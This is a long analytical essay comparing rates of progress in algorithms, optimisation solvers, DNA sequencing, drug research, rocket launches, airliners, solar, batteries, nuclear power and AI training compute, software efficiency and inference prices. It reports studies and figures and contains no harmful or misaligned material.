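| 10,000 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 750× | 1.18× |
| 1 million | 1 million | 19.9 | 50,000× | 1.31× |
| 100 million | 100 million | 26.6 | 3.8 million× | 1.46× |

An algorithm's rate of improvement can only be stated for a given problem size. Depending on that size, a single discovery can look slower than corn breeding or faster than Moore's law.

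Sherry and Thompson calculated rates of improvement for 110 algorithm families at three problem sizes. The median family improved by 6% a year (1.06×) for n = 1,000, by 15% (1.15×) for n = 1 million and by 28% (1.28×) for n = 1 billion. The share of families that improved faster than hardware was 18% at the smallest size, 30% at the middle size and 43% at the largest. Just under half of the families barely improved at any size, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year (over 11×).

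Those extreme rates come from problems whose first algorithm needed exponentially many steps, which made even inputs of modest size n impractical until someone found a better method. One example is arranging a search tree so that the average lookup is as short as possible. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced the number of steps from exponential to O(n³), and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to O(n log n), which has not been improved since. Most algorithmic progress comes in one or two large jumps followed by decades without improvement, whereas chips improved much more smoothly.

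Progress on these families also slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson can't tell whether the remaining improvements were too hard to find, many algorithms were already as good as possible, or researchers had moved to approximate methods. The last possibility matters here because their survey excludes approximate methods, which are common in machine learning.

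### Planning software on identical computers

Step counts are theoretical, but planning software offers a direct test of algorithmic progress because companies have sold it for decades and researchers can run old and new versions on the same machine. A linear program is the problem of finding the best plan within set limits, such as the cheapest way to run a refinery, when every cost and limit is a weighted sum of the quantities being chosen. In a mixed-integer program, some of those quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories to build, which usually makes the problem much harder. Software that solves both kinds of problem is called a solver.

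Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, tested successive versions of CPLEX, a solver he had helped develop. From 1988 to 2004, better algorithms made solving linear programs about 3,300× faster, and better machines made it 1,600× faster. For integer programs, he ran twelve versions on identical computers with 1,892 real problems and multiplied together the speed-ups from each version to the next, which gave a total of over 29,000× for 1991–2007. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar record as a doubling every 13 months for 21 years, or 1.90× a year.

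*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly and found a speed-up of only 67.9×. The two results differ by a factor of more than 400. Bixby and Lodi both stopped any run after 30,000 seconds, and the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems in that time. A problem that would have taken it ten years therefore counts as taking about eight hours, which makes Lodi's figure too low. Each of Bixby's steps uses only the problems that at least one of two neighbouring versions could solve. This set changes from step to step, so Bixby's figure, the product of the steps, does not describe the speed-up on any real collection of problems.

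Koch and colleagues avoided most of this trouble by reporting two results separately. They ran the best solvers from about 2001 and from 2020 on a modern computer and used the fastest result from each era for each problem. On problems that both eras could solve within a day, the new solvers were 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for integer programs. The newest collection of 240 integer problems also included 149 that no old solver could finish in a day, which the new solvers finished in 104 seconds on average.

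Koch and colleagues also show that a single speed-up figure can easily be misleading, because it depends on the time limit used. When they counted each unsolved problem as taking the full time limit, the integer speed-up was 37× with a one-hour limit and 335× with a 24-hour limit.

| Comparison | Period | Total gain | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, CPLEX | 1988–2004 | 3,300× | 1.66× |
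| Integer programs, CPLEX, steps multiplied | 1991–2007 | 29,000× | 1.90× |
| Integer programs, CPLEX, first against last | 1991–2007 | 68× | 1.30× |
| Linear programs, best solvers | 2001–2020 | 9× | 1.12× |
| Integer programs, best solvers | 2001–2020 | 50× | 1.22× |
| Same old solver, new hardware | 2001–2020 | 20× | 1.16× |

The safest estimate for integer programs is Koch and colleagues' rate of 1.22× a year, alongside the fact that many problems went from impossible to easy. Larger figures still circulate. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) multiplies a software gain of 780,000× by a hardware gain of 570,000× to claim a total speedup of 450 billion× since the early 1990s. Koch and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 1,000× over two decades of integer programming, including hardware.

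The hardware row is surprisingly low. Moore's law would multiply the number of transistors by about 1,000 in 20 years, but an old solver ran only 20 times faster on the new machine because it could not use the extra cores. Algorithms and hardware therefore contributed about equally to this kind of work, as Grace had found. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider found a similar balance for SAT solvers. They ran 2019 solvers on computers from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

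Solvers seem to have improved more slowly as they matured. By 2012 Bixby saw essentially no progress in the standard linear programming algorithms since 2004, though he reported that Gurobi, a newer solver, had become 16.2 times faster between its first version in 2009 and version 5.0 in 2012. Gurobi's developer advertises a 91-fold gain since version 1.1. If the tests are comparable, all the versions after 5.0 added less than a sixfold gain. Koch and colleagues were more optimistic in 2022. They thought that hardware gains had mostly ended for this kind of work but that every new release still brought better algorithms, which counts somewhat against Hanson's idea that hardware sets the pace.

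### The AI-generated results of November 2026

In October and November 2026, AI systems solved three problems about the asymptotic complexity of algorithms, all of which had been open for decades.

The most famous example is multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, called matrices, which takes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. The schoolbook method needs about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and later researchers brought it down to just above 2.37 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka 2026) then gave an explicit algorithm with that exponent. On November 24, OpenAI released a 111-page proof, partly checked by computer, that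 no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier 2026) notes that this result contradicts the long-standing conjecture that multiplying matrices takes hardly longer than writing them down.

This will not necessarily make AI training cheaper. Lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 saves a factor of n^0.12, which is only about 3 for matrices with 10,000 rows, and the constant multipliers could easily cancel that. The record-setting methods from 1990 onwards had such large constants that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. If the new method needed a million times n^2.25 steps, it would beat the schoolbook method only when n^0.75 exceeded a million, which means matrices with more than 100 million rows and 10 quadrillion entries. The true constant may be much smaller, but it will determine whether anyone uses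 the method. Sherry and Thompson found that constants did not generally grow as algorithms improved, so matrix multiplication is unusual.

Linear programming has an even better example of the gap between theory and practice. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found the first algorithm that could solve any linear program in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Bixby writes that people soon gave up using it for real calculations. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that the method behind it has never performed well in practice, while a version of the older simplex method, which lacks a polynomial-time guarantee, has done astonishingly well. Narendra Karmarkar's polynomial-time algorithm of 1984 was far more useful. It led to one of the two main kinds of method now used to solve large linear programs, and it also prompted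 researchers to improve the simplex method.

The second November result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, described it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). "Strongly" means that the number of arithmetic steps depends on how many quantities and limits the problem has, not on how many digits the numbers have. The algorithm could prove slow in practice, like Khachiyan's, or fast, like Karmarkar's. Only tests on real problems, like those of Koch and colleagues, can show which.

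The third is a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the problem of finding the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. A deterministic algorithm makes no random choices, and a linear-time algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that an OpenAI model had generated all the main ideas, which they had then checked and simplified. Earlier deterministic methods were already within a factor of about five of linear time for any network that a computer could store, so there was little practical speed left to gain.

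These results matter more as evidence about the pace of discovery. Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved a smaller share of algorithm families after the 1970s, and one explanation they considered was that the remaining improvements were too hard to find. AI systems found three more improvements within about two months. OpenAI's lower bound rules out a better exponent for matrix multiplication.

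## The historical record of biomedicine, aerospace and energy

Biomedicine, aerospace and energy each contain both fast-improving and slow-improving technologies, although people often call these fields stagnant. The table shows the main records as yearly factors, using performance per dollar where the record is a cost. A factor below 1× means the measure got worse.

| Field | Measure | Period | Yearly factor |
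|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | Human genomes sequenced per dollar | 2001–2022 | 1.80× |
| Biomedicine | New drugs per research dollar | 1950–2010 | 0.93× |
| Aerospace | Payload to orbit per dollar | 1960–2025 | 1.05× |
| Aerospace | Airliner speed | since 1958 | about 1.00× |
| Energy | Solar module capacity per dollar | 1975–2023 | 1.13× |
| Energy | Battery storage per dollar | 2010–2026 | 1.17× |
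| Energy | Nuclear capacity per construction dollar, US | since the late 1960s | below 1.00× |

Only DNA sequencing beat the 1.41× of Moore's law.

### DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked its sequencing centres' costs from 2001 to 2022. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the figures. DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* reports that it cost $525 by 2022. The cost fell about 180,000-fold in just under 21 years, compared with about 1,300-fold if it had followed Moore's law. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) notes that NHGRI's figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real improvement was slightly faster.

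The cost per genome fell most suddenly in 2008, by about 75%, because the sequencing centres changed their method. They replaced Sanger sequencing, which reads relatively few pieces of DNA at a time, with machines that read huge numbers of short pieces in parallel.

The task also became easier. From 2008, NHGRI's figures cover resequencing, in which the centres compare short pieces of DNA with a known human genome. This takes less data than sequencing a species for the first time. NHGRI allowed for the shorter pieces by assuming that the new machines read each part of the genome 30 times on average, compared with six for Sanger sequencing. Its figures leave out quality control and most data analysis, so they understate the cost of a usable genome.

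Sequencing costs seem to have fallen more slowly since 2022, though the only evidence is from advertising. Ultima Genomics, which makes sequencing machines, launched in 2022 with a claim that the biotechnology magazine GEN summarised as "the $100 genome has arrived". Ultima Genomics (2025) advertised an $80 genome, and Ultima Genomics (2026) advertised a $60 one in October. If the company counted the same costs each time, its price fell by a factor of only about 1.12 a year. Customers still pay much more. In August, Human Longevity (2026) began selling what it calls clinical-grade whole genome sequencing for $599, about ten times Ultima's latest figure.

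Farmer and Lafond estimated that sequencing costs fell 2.32× a year, using a shorter record that included the 2008 drop. A forecaster who extrapolated that rate would have expected a genome to cost well under a dollar by now.

### Eroom's law

Drug research became less productive while its tools became cheaper. In the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the drug industry analyst Jack Scannell counts the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending. The number fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* estimates a fall of about 80-fold, with the number halving roughly every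 nine years. That rate is a fall of about 7% a year, or a yearly factor of 0.93×.

The number of new drugs per research dollar measures research productivity, so it shouldn't be compared directly with a transistor count. The FDA approved about 20 to 30 drugs a year until around 2010, and has approved about twice as many a year since. The number of new drugs per dollar fell because companies spent far more on each one. The chip industry would also look less impressive if measured by new chips per research dollar, because its research teams have grown so much.

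The medicines available to patients kept improving throughout the decline. New drugs add to the old ones, and when a patent expires, other companies can sell generic copies, often for about 10% of the original price. Scannell reports that generics now make up over 90% of American prescriptions. The best measure of progress in drugs might be the years of healthy life that patients gain, but nobody can measure that precisely. Counting approvals is a crude substitute. It gives a Covid vaccine that protected billions of people the same weight as a drug slightly better than its rivals, and it treats an approval from the 1960s as equal to one today, although the FDA now demands much more evidence.

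### Whether drug research has recovered since 2010

The long decline ended around 2010, but a recovery since then is less certain. The number of approvals suggests a modest one, while the number of patients eligible for each new drug has fallen, partly because companies now develop more drugs for rare diseases. If each drug helps fewer people, a rise in approvals overstates the gain.

Clinical trials provide some evidence of recovery. A candidate drug usually goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in many more patients. *The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 50,000 drug projects between 1990 and 2017 and counted a project as failing a phase if it did not reach the next one within four years. Failure rates were lower for phases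 begun in 2010–2013 than in 2000–2009, though still higher than in the 1990s. The fall was not statistically significant in Phase III, where failures are especially expensive. The study measured success rates but not spending, so its results are compatible with each new drug still costing more than the last.

A later and broader study had less encouraging results. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the finances of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. It found that research efficiency had stabilised but had not begun a sustained recovery, mainly because so many drugs still failed in late trials. It estimated the current cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion, including the cost of failures.

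Financial returns on drug research have risen since 2022, but they depend heavily on one class of drugs. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that the expected annual return on research at the largest drug companies fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.5% in 2019, rose briefly during the pandemic, dropped to 1.2% in 2022 and reached 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, which treat obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. Because these returns are based on sales forecasts, a drug with a huge market can raise them even if research has become no more efficient. The average cost of developing a drug rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, or 5.5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

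Together these studies support the view that the decline stopped. They don't show that drug research is getting steadily more productive.

### Why cheaper tools did not produce cheaper drugs

Scannell's explanation begins with the success of older drugs. Cheap generics already treat many common conditions well, so a new drug for one of these conditions has to be better than the generic. Companies therefore concentrate on diseases that earlier research failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease and some cancers.

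These are also the diseases for which laboratory tests are least reliable. Before trying a drug on people, researchers test it in animals, cells or computer simulations, which they call models of the disease. A model has high predictive validity if it ranks candidate drugs in the same order as tests on patients would. Animal models of bacterial infection did this well and led to many good antibiotics. Once those drugs became cheap generics, companies had little reason to keep using those models, so the models still in use are disproportionately ones that have not led to good drugs.

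Scannell argues that predictive validity usually matters more than the number of drugs tested. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that laboratory scores and real effects in patients both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ. If a company tests N candidates and chooses the one with the highest score, its expected real effect, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

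ρ × M(N)

where M(N) is the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve. M(N) is about 2.5 for 100 candidates and only 3.9 for 10,000. A company that tests 100 candidates with a correlation of 0.5 can therefore expect a drug 1.25 standard deviations above average. If it tests 10,000 candidates with a correlation of 0.3, it can expect only 1.16. A hundred times as much testing doesn't make up for the poorer model.

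This would explain how the cost of sequencing, chemistry and automated screening could fall by orders of magnitude without making new drugs cheaper. It also fits the modest recovery after 2010. Genetic methods have helped researchers build better models of rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, and companies have developed more drugs for those diseases. But this is only one pattern, and Scannell's theory explains it after the fact. He also says that the causes of the decline are less clear than the decline itself.

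Safety testing and regulation have also raised costs. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* lists among the causes rising standards of evidence, regulators' lower tolerance of risk, and companies' habit of adding staff and complexity. It also suggests that the shift from animal tests to screening against chosen molecular targets may have done harm. Scannell notes that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s treated many patients as experimental material, which may have been very productive but would horrify people today. Part of the slowdown therefore results from society's choice of greater safety, though none of these works measures how much.

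The pandemic showed that drug development can go faster. Deloitte reports that average development times fell when regulators became more flexible and companies agreed on trial plans in advance, but that the urgency faded afterwards. Covid vaccines are a favourable example, because governments paid much of the cost and widespread infection made trials quicker.

Companies also have weak incentives to build better models. A patent protects a new chemical, but once a company uses a better model to show that an approach to treating a disease works in patients, its competitors can use the same approach. So companies may keep spending too little on what Scannell thinks is the main bottleneck.

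### Success rates of AI-designed drugs

AI has helped drugs through Phase I trials, but there is no sign yet that it has improved their chances in Phase II. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares small biotechnology companies' projects that used AI with similar projects that did not. In the latest three-year period, 75% of the AI projects passed Phase I, a substantially higher share than of the projects without AI. The two groups had about the same success rate in Phase II, and too few AI projects had finished Phase III for a comparison.

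We would expect this pattern if Scannell's argument is right. Most of the AI projects used AI to design a molecule for a biological target that researchers already knew. A better molecule may be safer and easier for the body to absorb, which helps in Phase I. But it won't cure the disease if the target is wrong, which companies often discover in Phase II. Fewer projects used AI to find the target itself, and their results will be a better test of whether AI can overcome the shortage of good disease models.

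Roland warns that the Phase I result comes from a small sample, and companies that use AI may also differ from others in which diseases they choose or how they run trials. Industry-wide success rates did not change from the year before, and development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade.

Even a real improvement in Phase I would reverse little of the decline described by Eroom's law. About 10% of the drugs that enter Phase I eventually win approval. If AI raised the Phase I success rate from 50% to 75% and changed nothing else, the overall success rate would rise from 10% to 15%. If costs per candidate stayed the same, this one-off 1.5× gain would reverse about five years of the 60-year decline.

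Scannell predicted that AI would have a modest overall effect on drug research in the near term because the available data on poorly treated diseases are so bad. The trial results so far are consistent with that prediction, but a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so the drugs now finishing trials began with much weaker AI systems than those of 2026. Even if today's models had already transformed the early stages of research, any improvement would be slow to appear in approval figures.

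### Rocket launches

Launch costs have fallen unevenly. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) estimates the cost of 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. The average cost of sending a kilogram to low Earth orbit, in 2024 dollars, fell 22-fold from $87,023 to $3,868, an average of 1.05× a year.

Launch costs fell by roughly 1.13× a year during the race to the Moon, reaching about $20,000 by the early 1970s. They stalled for about two decades after the United States ended the Apollo programme and retired the Saturn V rocket, then fell again from the early 1990s by about 1.05× a year on average. Because of the long stall, the trend line that Terzi and Nicoli fit to the whole period falls by only 2.9% a year, while the annual decline calculated from the first and last years alone is 4.7%.

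Terzi and Nicoli also fitted an experience curve. Each doubling of the total payload ever launched cut the average cost by 21.2%, slightly more than the 20.2% they give for solar modules, so they describe launch as learning faster than solar. But solar production has doubled many more times, and between 1975 and 2023 solar improved by 1.13× a year, compared with 1.04× for launch. The yearly rate is the one that matters for a forecast by date.

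The overall learning rate reflects both falling costs within each family of rockets and customers moving to cheaper families. Before 1995, all of the fall in costs came from customers moving, while costs within families rose. Since then both have contributed, but the move to cheaper rockets has been more important. Within a family, each doubling of payload cut costs by only about 6%. Launch companies therefore made most of their progress by introducing new designs and selling them widely, rather than by repeating old ones.

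Launch costs began falling faster around 2010, when SpaceX introduced its Falcon 9 rocket. In Choi's *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960* (2026), Terzi attributes the acceleration to the Falcon 9 and to the large-scale reuse of rockets. Reuse can't explain the first few years of the acceleration, because SpaceX did not fly a used Falcon 9 booster until 2017. The rocket was already cheap when the company threw it away after each flight. Reuse probably helped sustain the fall, but the study does not separate its effect from the effects of the original design and growing demand. Payload grew by 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and by 31% a year after 2020.

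Demand and politics probably caused the stall of the 1970s and 1980s. Governments used their own countries' rockets whatever the cost, and after Apollo they had less need for very large ones. Physical limits can't have kept costs at $20,000, because costs fell from about 2010 under the same laws of physics. Terzi and Nicoli find that each doubling of payload cut costs by 17% during the Cold War and by 44% afterwards, which supports this explanation. However, several things changed from 1989 onwards, and comparing two periods can't show which change mattered.

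These figures also leave out the cost of designing the rockets, and they measure costs, which may differ from what customers pay. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* (2026) reports that SpaceX now launches about 80% of the world's payload, so it has room to keep its prices high. Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast is a cost of $300 per kilogram by 2040. To reach that, costs would have to fall by a factor of 1.19 a year for 15 years, much faster than the long-run rate. The forecast also assumes that payload keeps growing at 13% a year. When they tested their method on data up to 2015, though, it tended to predict too small a fall.

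### Airliners

Smil's figures show that airliners have hardly become faster since the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. The fuel that new jets burn per passenger-kilometre has fallen by only about 1% a year since 1970, an improvement of 1.01× a year. Safety has improved the fastest of the three, at 1.08× a year.

Physics explains much of the stall in speed. Drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so flying slightly faster than today's airliners burns much more fuel. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it used several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and few travellers would pay the fares. The United States also banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of their noise, which closed many routes that might have been profitable.

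Drag is known to make faster flight more expensive, but the effect of the ban is harder to judge because nobody knows what manufacturers would have built without it. Manufacturers also had good reason to work on cost and safety instead of speed, because once airlines had jets, most passengers gained more from cheaper tickets and safer flights than from saving another hour.

### Solar modules and batteries

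Solar modules are the best-known case of fast progress in energy. According to Terzi and Nicoli, their price fell 419-fold, from $130 per watt in 1975 to $0.31 in 2023, in 2023 dollars. Better conversion of sunlight can explain only a small part of this fall, because cells already converted several percent of sunlight in 1975 and can never convert more than 100%. Most of the fall came from making panels more cheaply. The price of solar electricity has fallen less, because modules are only part of a solar power station.

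Lithium-ion batteries improved faster over a shorter period. The research firm BloombergNEF has surveyed battery pack prices every year since 2010. *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher, 2025) reports that the inflation-adjusted price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. The price fell by an average of 16% a year, so a dollar bought 1.19× as much battery capacity each year.

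The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose by 5% to $117 per kilowatt-hour in the December 2026 survey, only the second annual rise since the survey began (Kothari, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*). EconoTimes (2026), in *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5%*, gives the 2025 price as $111, apparently because the new survey uses 2026 dollars. The yearly factor for 2010–2026 is therefore about 1.17×.

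The rise came mainly from demand, trade policy and taxes. Prices rose by 23% for grid-storage packs but by only 2% for electric-car packs. They rose by 16% in North America, where tariffs and a shift to local factories added to costs, and fell by 4% in Europe, which could still buy cheap Chinese batteries. Raw material costs probably contributed too. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that lithium cost more than twice as much at the start of 2026 as a year earlier.

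The previous year's fall in prices also had causes other than better technology. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributed it partly to excess factory capacity, intense competition and a shift towards cheaper iron-based cells. Prices of packs for grid storage fell 45% in 2025 because Chinese factories were making far more of them than customers were installing. When demand caught up, prices rebounded. BloombergNEF had wrongly expected another fall in 2026, and it still expects prices to fall over the longer term, though more gradually than before.

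Prices over 15 years are much more informative than prices over one, since a 93% fall is too large to come from manufacturers cutting their profit margins. But prices don't measure physical performance. In the records of Magee's group, the energy that a battery stores per kilogram improved by only 1.07× a year. That slower rate is more useful for forecasting electric aircraft, for which weight is critical, while the price is more useful for planning a power grid.

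### Nuclear power as the contrary case

Nuclear power is evidence that a technology can become more expensive as people build more of it. The cost of building reactors in the United States has risen steeply since the late 1960s. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, compared with an early estimate of about $14 billion. The second one started commercial operation in 2024, about seven years late.

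Regulation is part of the reason American reactors became more expensive to build. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators changed safety requirements while many plants were under construction, and builders had to redo finished work. But costs had already been rising for a decade. American utilities also ordered many different designs, and when orders stopped, the industry lost experienced workers and suppliers. South Korea built similar reactors repeatedly and avoided this kind of increase, so rising costs are unlikely to be physically unavoidable. However, countries differ in wages, regulation and how they report costs, so the comparison does not show how much of the American increase came from safety rules.

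The evidence that American costs rose is much stronger than the evidence for any single explanation, and the same is true of the decline in drug research. This makes it hard to know whether AI would face a similar slowdown. Regulation could slow the release of AI systems, as it slows the approval of drugs, and a shortage of chips or electricity could raise costs, as a shortage of grid batteries did in 2026. But developers can test many changes to an AI model within hours or days, without waiting for patients to recover or for a reactor to be built.

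## Measurements of progress in AI systems

Researchers measure AI progress by how much computing goes into training a model, how much of that computing is saved by better software, how much it costs to use a model with a given level of performance, and how capable the best models are. All four have risen or improved quickly. Only the third is the same kind of measure as dollars per kilowatt-hour of electricity or dollars per kilogram launched into orbit.

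### Training compute

Companies seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model, so analysts estimate it. For a language model, they can multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six, because training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. If a model's size is secret, analysts can instead multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run.

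Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. This is the 5× a year mentioned earlier, and it amounts to a roughly 10,000-fold increase over the period.

Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen by 3.5× a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.4 for everything else, and better chips can account for nearly all of that. Training compute is therefore comparable to the total payload that rockets carry each year, which has grown by 1.31× a year since 2020, rather than to the cost per kilogram. Total payload can also grow through higher spending, without any improvement in the rockets.

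Companies will find it hard to keep up this pace. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. If the largest training run grows 5× a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5×, the run's share of that supply doubles every year. If the largest run needed 3% of the supply one year, the largest run five years later would need nearly all of it.

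### Software efficiency

The simplest way to measure software efficiency is to pick a level of capability, find models that reached it at different dates, and see how quickly the training compute they used fell. The results are very noisy, as Anson Ho, who worked on several of the main estimates, explains in Epoch AI's newsletter. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that one comparison to a full year would imply that software efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

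A statistical model avoids such absurd results by using many AI models at once. In its simplest form, it assumes that

capability = a × log₁₀(C) + b × t

where C is training compute and t is the date in years. Here a is the gain from ten times more compute, and b is the gain from a year of better software. A year of software progress is then worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(b/a), which is the compute-equivalent gain. If a and b are both 10 points, software efficiency improves by 10× a year.

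For some time, the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found an improvement of about 3× a year. Later studies mostly found faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found 6× by its main method, and 10× and 20× by two others. Scher (2025) found a median of 16×, while Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found 3×. The table gives the central figures that Epoch AI lists. The ranges are 95% intervals, except for Scher's and Ho's, which are 80%.

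| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher's overall guess | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's best guess, for all stages of training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Parker Whitfill has raised the serious objection that the statistical approach assumes every company has equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. Suppose that ten times more compute adds 10 points to a model's score and a year of better software also adds 10, so the true rate of software progress is 10× a year. A large company trains with ten times as much compute as a small one. If the large company also has better software, worth another 10 points, its model will score 20 points higher. Attributing all 20 points to compute,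 as the statistical approach does, gives an estimate for software progress of 10^(10/20), or only 3.2× a year. If instead the small company has the better software, by 5 points, the gap shrinks to 5 points. The statistical approach then underestimates the effect of compute, and its estimate for software progress rises to 10^(10/5), or 100× a year.

The bias can therefore make estimates of progress too high or too low. Ho concedes that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of his papers estimated. Measured on a logarithmic scale, a rate nine times slower than 6× a year is about 1.2× a year, which is how fast solvers for integer programs improved. Correcting the bias would require good data on how each company's software differs from its rivals', and companies keep most of that data secret.

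Ho's own guess of 10× is higher than the older estimates partly because those estimates mostly leave out post-training, the stages after a model has learned from large amounts of text. Companies now use reinforcement learning in these stages to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models alone gave an efficiency gain of roughly 10×. But there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend.

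There are also reasons to suspect that 10× is too high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year implies a nearly million-fold gain between them. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models are not so different in design. Some of the measured gain may come from how analysts count compute. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, and analysts usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation saves compute for anyone who already has the large model, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the large model.

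One direct comparison supports a lower figure. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU. Ho calculates a rate of 2× to 5× a year from the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among GPT models without reasoning.

On this evidence, the lower half of Ho's range seems more likely than the upper half, but even 2× a year would exceed genome sequencing's 1.80×. The fairest comparison is with other software. Solvers and language models both now need fewer operations for the same result, and on most of these estimates language models have improved much faster than solvers.

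### The price of a given level of performance

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It used the cost of running the whole test, which depends on the number of tokens a model produces and the price of each token. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

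This price can fall because chips get cheaper, because sellers accept smaller profits, or because models need less computation. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the last of these. They looked only at open-weight models, which any company with enough chips can sell access to. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of running them, so a fall in price is less likely to come from shrinking profits. The researchers then divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining decline, about 3× a year, to better algorithms. If hardware prices fell by about 1.5× a year, this implies that the price of open-weight models fell by about 4.5× a year.

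The separation is imperfect because companies that host open-weight models may still sell at a loss to win customers, or cut their profits later. The 3× also overlaps with the gains in training efficiency, because a smaller model that matches an older, larger one is cheaper to train and to run. Multiplying the two rates would count some progress twice.

Zhu's estimate for January 2025 to July 2026 is much lower, at 1.67× a year, and the top of Zhu's range is 2.4×. The two studies cover different periods, and Zhu used list prices and a general level of capability, while Gundlach and colleagues used the cost of particular tests. Prices may have fallen faster before 2025, or developers may have made the most progress on closely watched tests. Until someone applies both methods to the same models and dates, the rate could plausibly be from under 2× to 10× a year.

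Price at fixed performance can fairly be compared with costs in other industries, because it is also the price of reaching a set standard. Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 5× to 10× a year is far above the rates for battery storage (1.17×), solar modules (1.13×) and rocket launches (1.05×). Battery storage became about 12 times cheaper between 2010 and 2026, and at Gundlach and colleagues' rate AI would become 12 times cheaper in 13 to 19 months. Zhu's central rate would still put AI ahead of all three, though slightly behind genome sequencing. The bottom of Zhu's range, 1.11×, would put AI behind batteries and solar modules.

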